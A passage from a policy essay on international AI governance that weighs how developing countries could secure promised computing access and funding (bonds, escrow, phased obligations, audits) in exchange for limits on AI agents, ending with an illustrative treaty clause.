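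Each centre lists the services it can provide on an "offer sheet". So far the services seem to be mostly training, though the network also plans to promote open computing infrastructure. A Saudi centre has taught an introductory AI course to 6,000 women from 86 countries. India's long-running training scheme for foreign officials has about 10,000 fully funded places a year, and India intends to use more of them for AI. But an offer sheet doesn't guarantee access, because a centre can withdraw an offer whenever its budget shrinks.

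Civil society groups want something more permanent. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* describes the two coalitions' plan for a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility with a central hub and research centres in many places. Researchers and innovators from developing countries would have access to it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has lasted since 1954 partly because a treaty obliges its member states to pay shares based on their national income, an obligation that would be harder to copy than the hub.

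The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests starting with computers that already exist. India could use its national supercomputers to host multilingual models, train government teams and give partner countries computing credits. This would be quicker and cheaper, but India could cut off access. Xinhua reported that participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of chips instead. None of these plans appears to have secure funding. Governments could discuss them at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The NYU Center on International Cooperation wants the first two Dialogues to produce an "AI Capacity and Access Framework".

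### Ways to bind the supplier

The Secretary-General's report discusses conditions on recipients more than conditions on donors. For example, it suggests releasing grants only as countries reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. This protects taxpayers from waste but gives a recipient country no remedy when a donor fails to pay.

Payment in advance is the most convincing device, because recipients don't have to trust a promise about money they already have. Donors dislike tying up billions, but they can borrow the money, as they do with vaccine bonds. Governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the proceeds immediately. If donors pledged $200 million a year for 15 years to AI, bonds at 4% interest would raise about $2.2 billion at once. The donors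 would pay $3 billion in total, including nearly $800 million in interest. A later government could stop paying only by defaulting on investors, which is much more awkward than cutting an aid budget.

Cancelled debt is also hard for a creditor to reinstate. The report suggests that creditors could forgive a country's debts if the country invests an equal sum in AI. But it also suggests making the relief depend on milestones, which would weaken this protection.

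With an escrow account, a third party holds the money until the conditions for its release are met. This suits parties that distrust each other, but the donors must have no control over the account. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York. A supplier can also put an AI model in escrow, for the holder to release if the service stops.

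If the limits on agents lapsed when promised access failed to arrive, recipients would have something to withdraw, which a General Assembly vote doesn't give them. But the threat works only if suppliers mind losing the limits. American officials would hardly notice if Malawi regained the right to build frontier agents, but they might care a great deal if Malaysia could again host developers who were evading the limits. Making a safeguard against dangerous agents depend on whether a European parliament cuts its aid in a recession would also be reckless. A safer version would release countries only from rules about buying and using agents, but that would remove the part of the threat that suppliers fear most.

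Phasing in a country's obligations reduces its losses if the supplier breaks its promise. The country in the invented case gives up $600 million a year by accepting the whole limit. If it accepted a quarter of the limit each year and the supplier defaulted after the first step, it would be losing $150 million a year when it discovered the default. After the last step, however, the supplier has no further concessions to wait for. States without nuclear weapons lost leverage in this way when they extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, so the AI obligations would need regular renewal.

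A supplier could also technically keep its promise while shrinking the list of permitted tools. Giving developing countries seats on the body that defines permitted AI would protect against this, and would give DR Congo and others some of the say in the rules that they have asked for. The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. Requiring both developed and developing countries to agree to a ban would let either group keep a dangerous tool legal, while requiring both to agree before a tool is permitted would let either block a useful one. A reasonable compromise would let either group suspend a tool for 90 days, after which it would become legal again unless both agreed to ban it.

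Independent reporting costs little, and phasing and lapses depend on it, because someone has to check whether the access was provided. The Secretary-General's report recommends annual public reports and independent evaluation. But the fund would report its spending only as a total, so a country might not be able to tell whether it had received its share.

Reports also need good measures. According to the same document, over 87% of graduates from Germany's course for officials had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. This figure is hard to interpret because one official can't implement a national strategy, and 59% of UN member states had no strategy in 2024. A health ministry would learn more from the number of days its X-ray software worked.

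### A sample clause

A clause that combines these devices might have the following terms, with invented numbers:

1. Before any developing country has to limit agents, donors pay two years of agreed costs into an account at a regional development bank. They then keep the balance at that level.
2. Suppliers hand over the weights of permitted task-specific tools for good. They deposit general models with regional centres, which run them for member countries.
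3. Each developing country takes on its obligations in four yearly steps. A step begins only after auditors confirm that at least 80% of the access due to that country in the past year has arrived. The obligations expire after eight years unless the country renews them.
4. If deliveries later fall below 80% in any year, the country may suspend its rules on buying and using agents until they recover. It must still turn away developers who are evading the limit.
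5. A country that breaks the limit gets no new chips, grants or model versions, but it keeps the tools it has.
6. A committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries defines permitted AI and appoints the auditors, who publish deliveries country by country.

The clause could easily fail before it took effect. If donors never filled the account, developing countries would not have to do anything, so they would not be cheated, but they would not have accepted any limit either. Given the Global Fund's record, this is the most likely outcome.

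A supplier might also appear to comply without ever sending the computers, by reaching 80% with a million chatbot accounts that nobody uses. Auditors could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each kind of help. The committee might also fail to keep up with the technology. If it took a year to approve a model, clinics would always be using old ones, and developers of agents would have a year to find gaps in the definition.

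The harder problem is the United States, whose companies supply many of the best models and chips. Its government rejects global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to let an international committee judge American deliveries. If the United States stayed out and refused export licences, money in a regional bank couldn't buy American chips. The other donors could still pay salaries, run the existing data centres and hand over the tools they own. A hospital that lost an American service would have up to two years of funding while it looked for another supplier, which is much more warning than FEWS NET users got.
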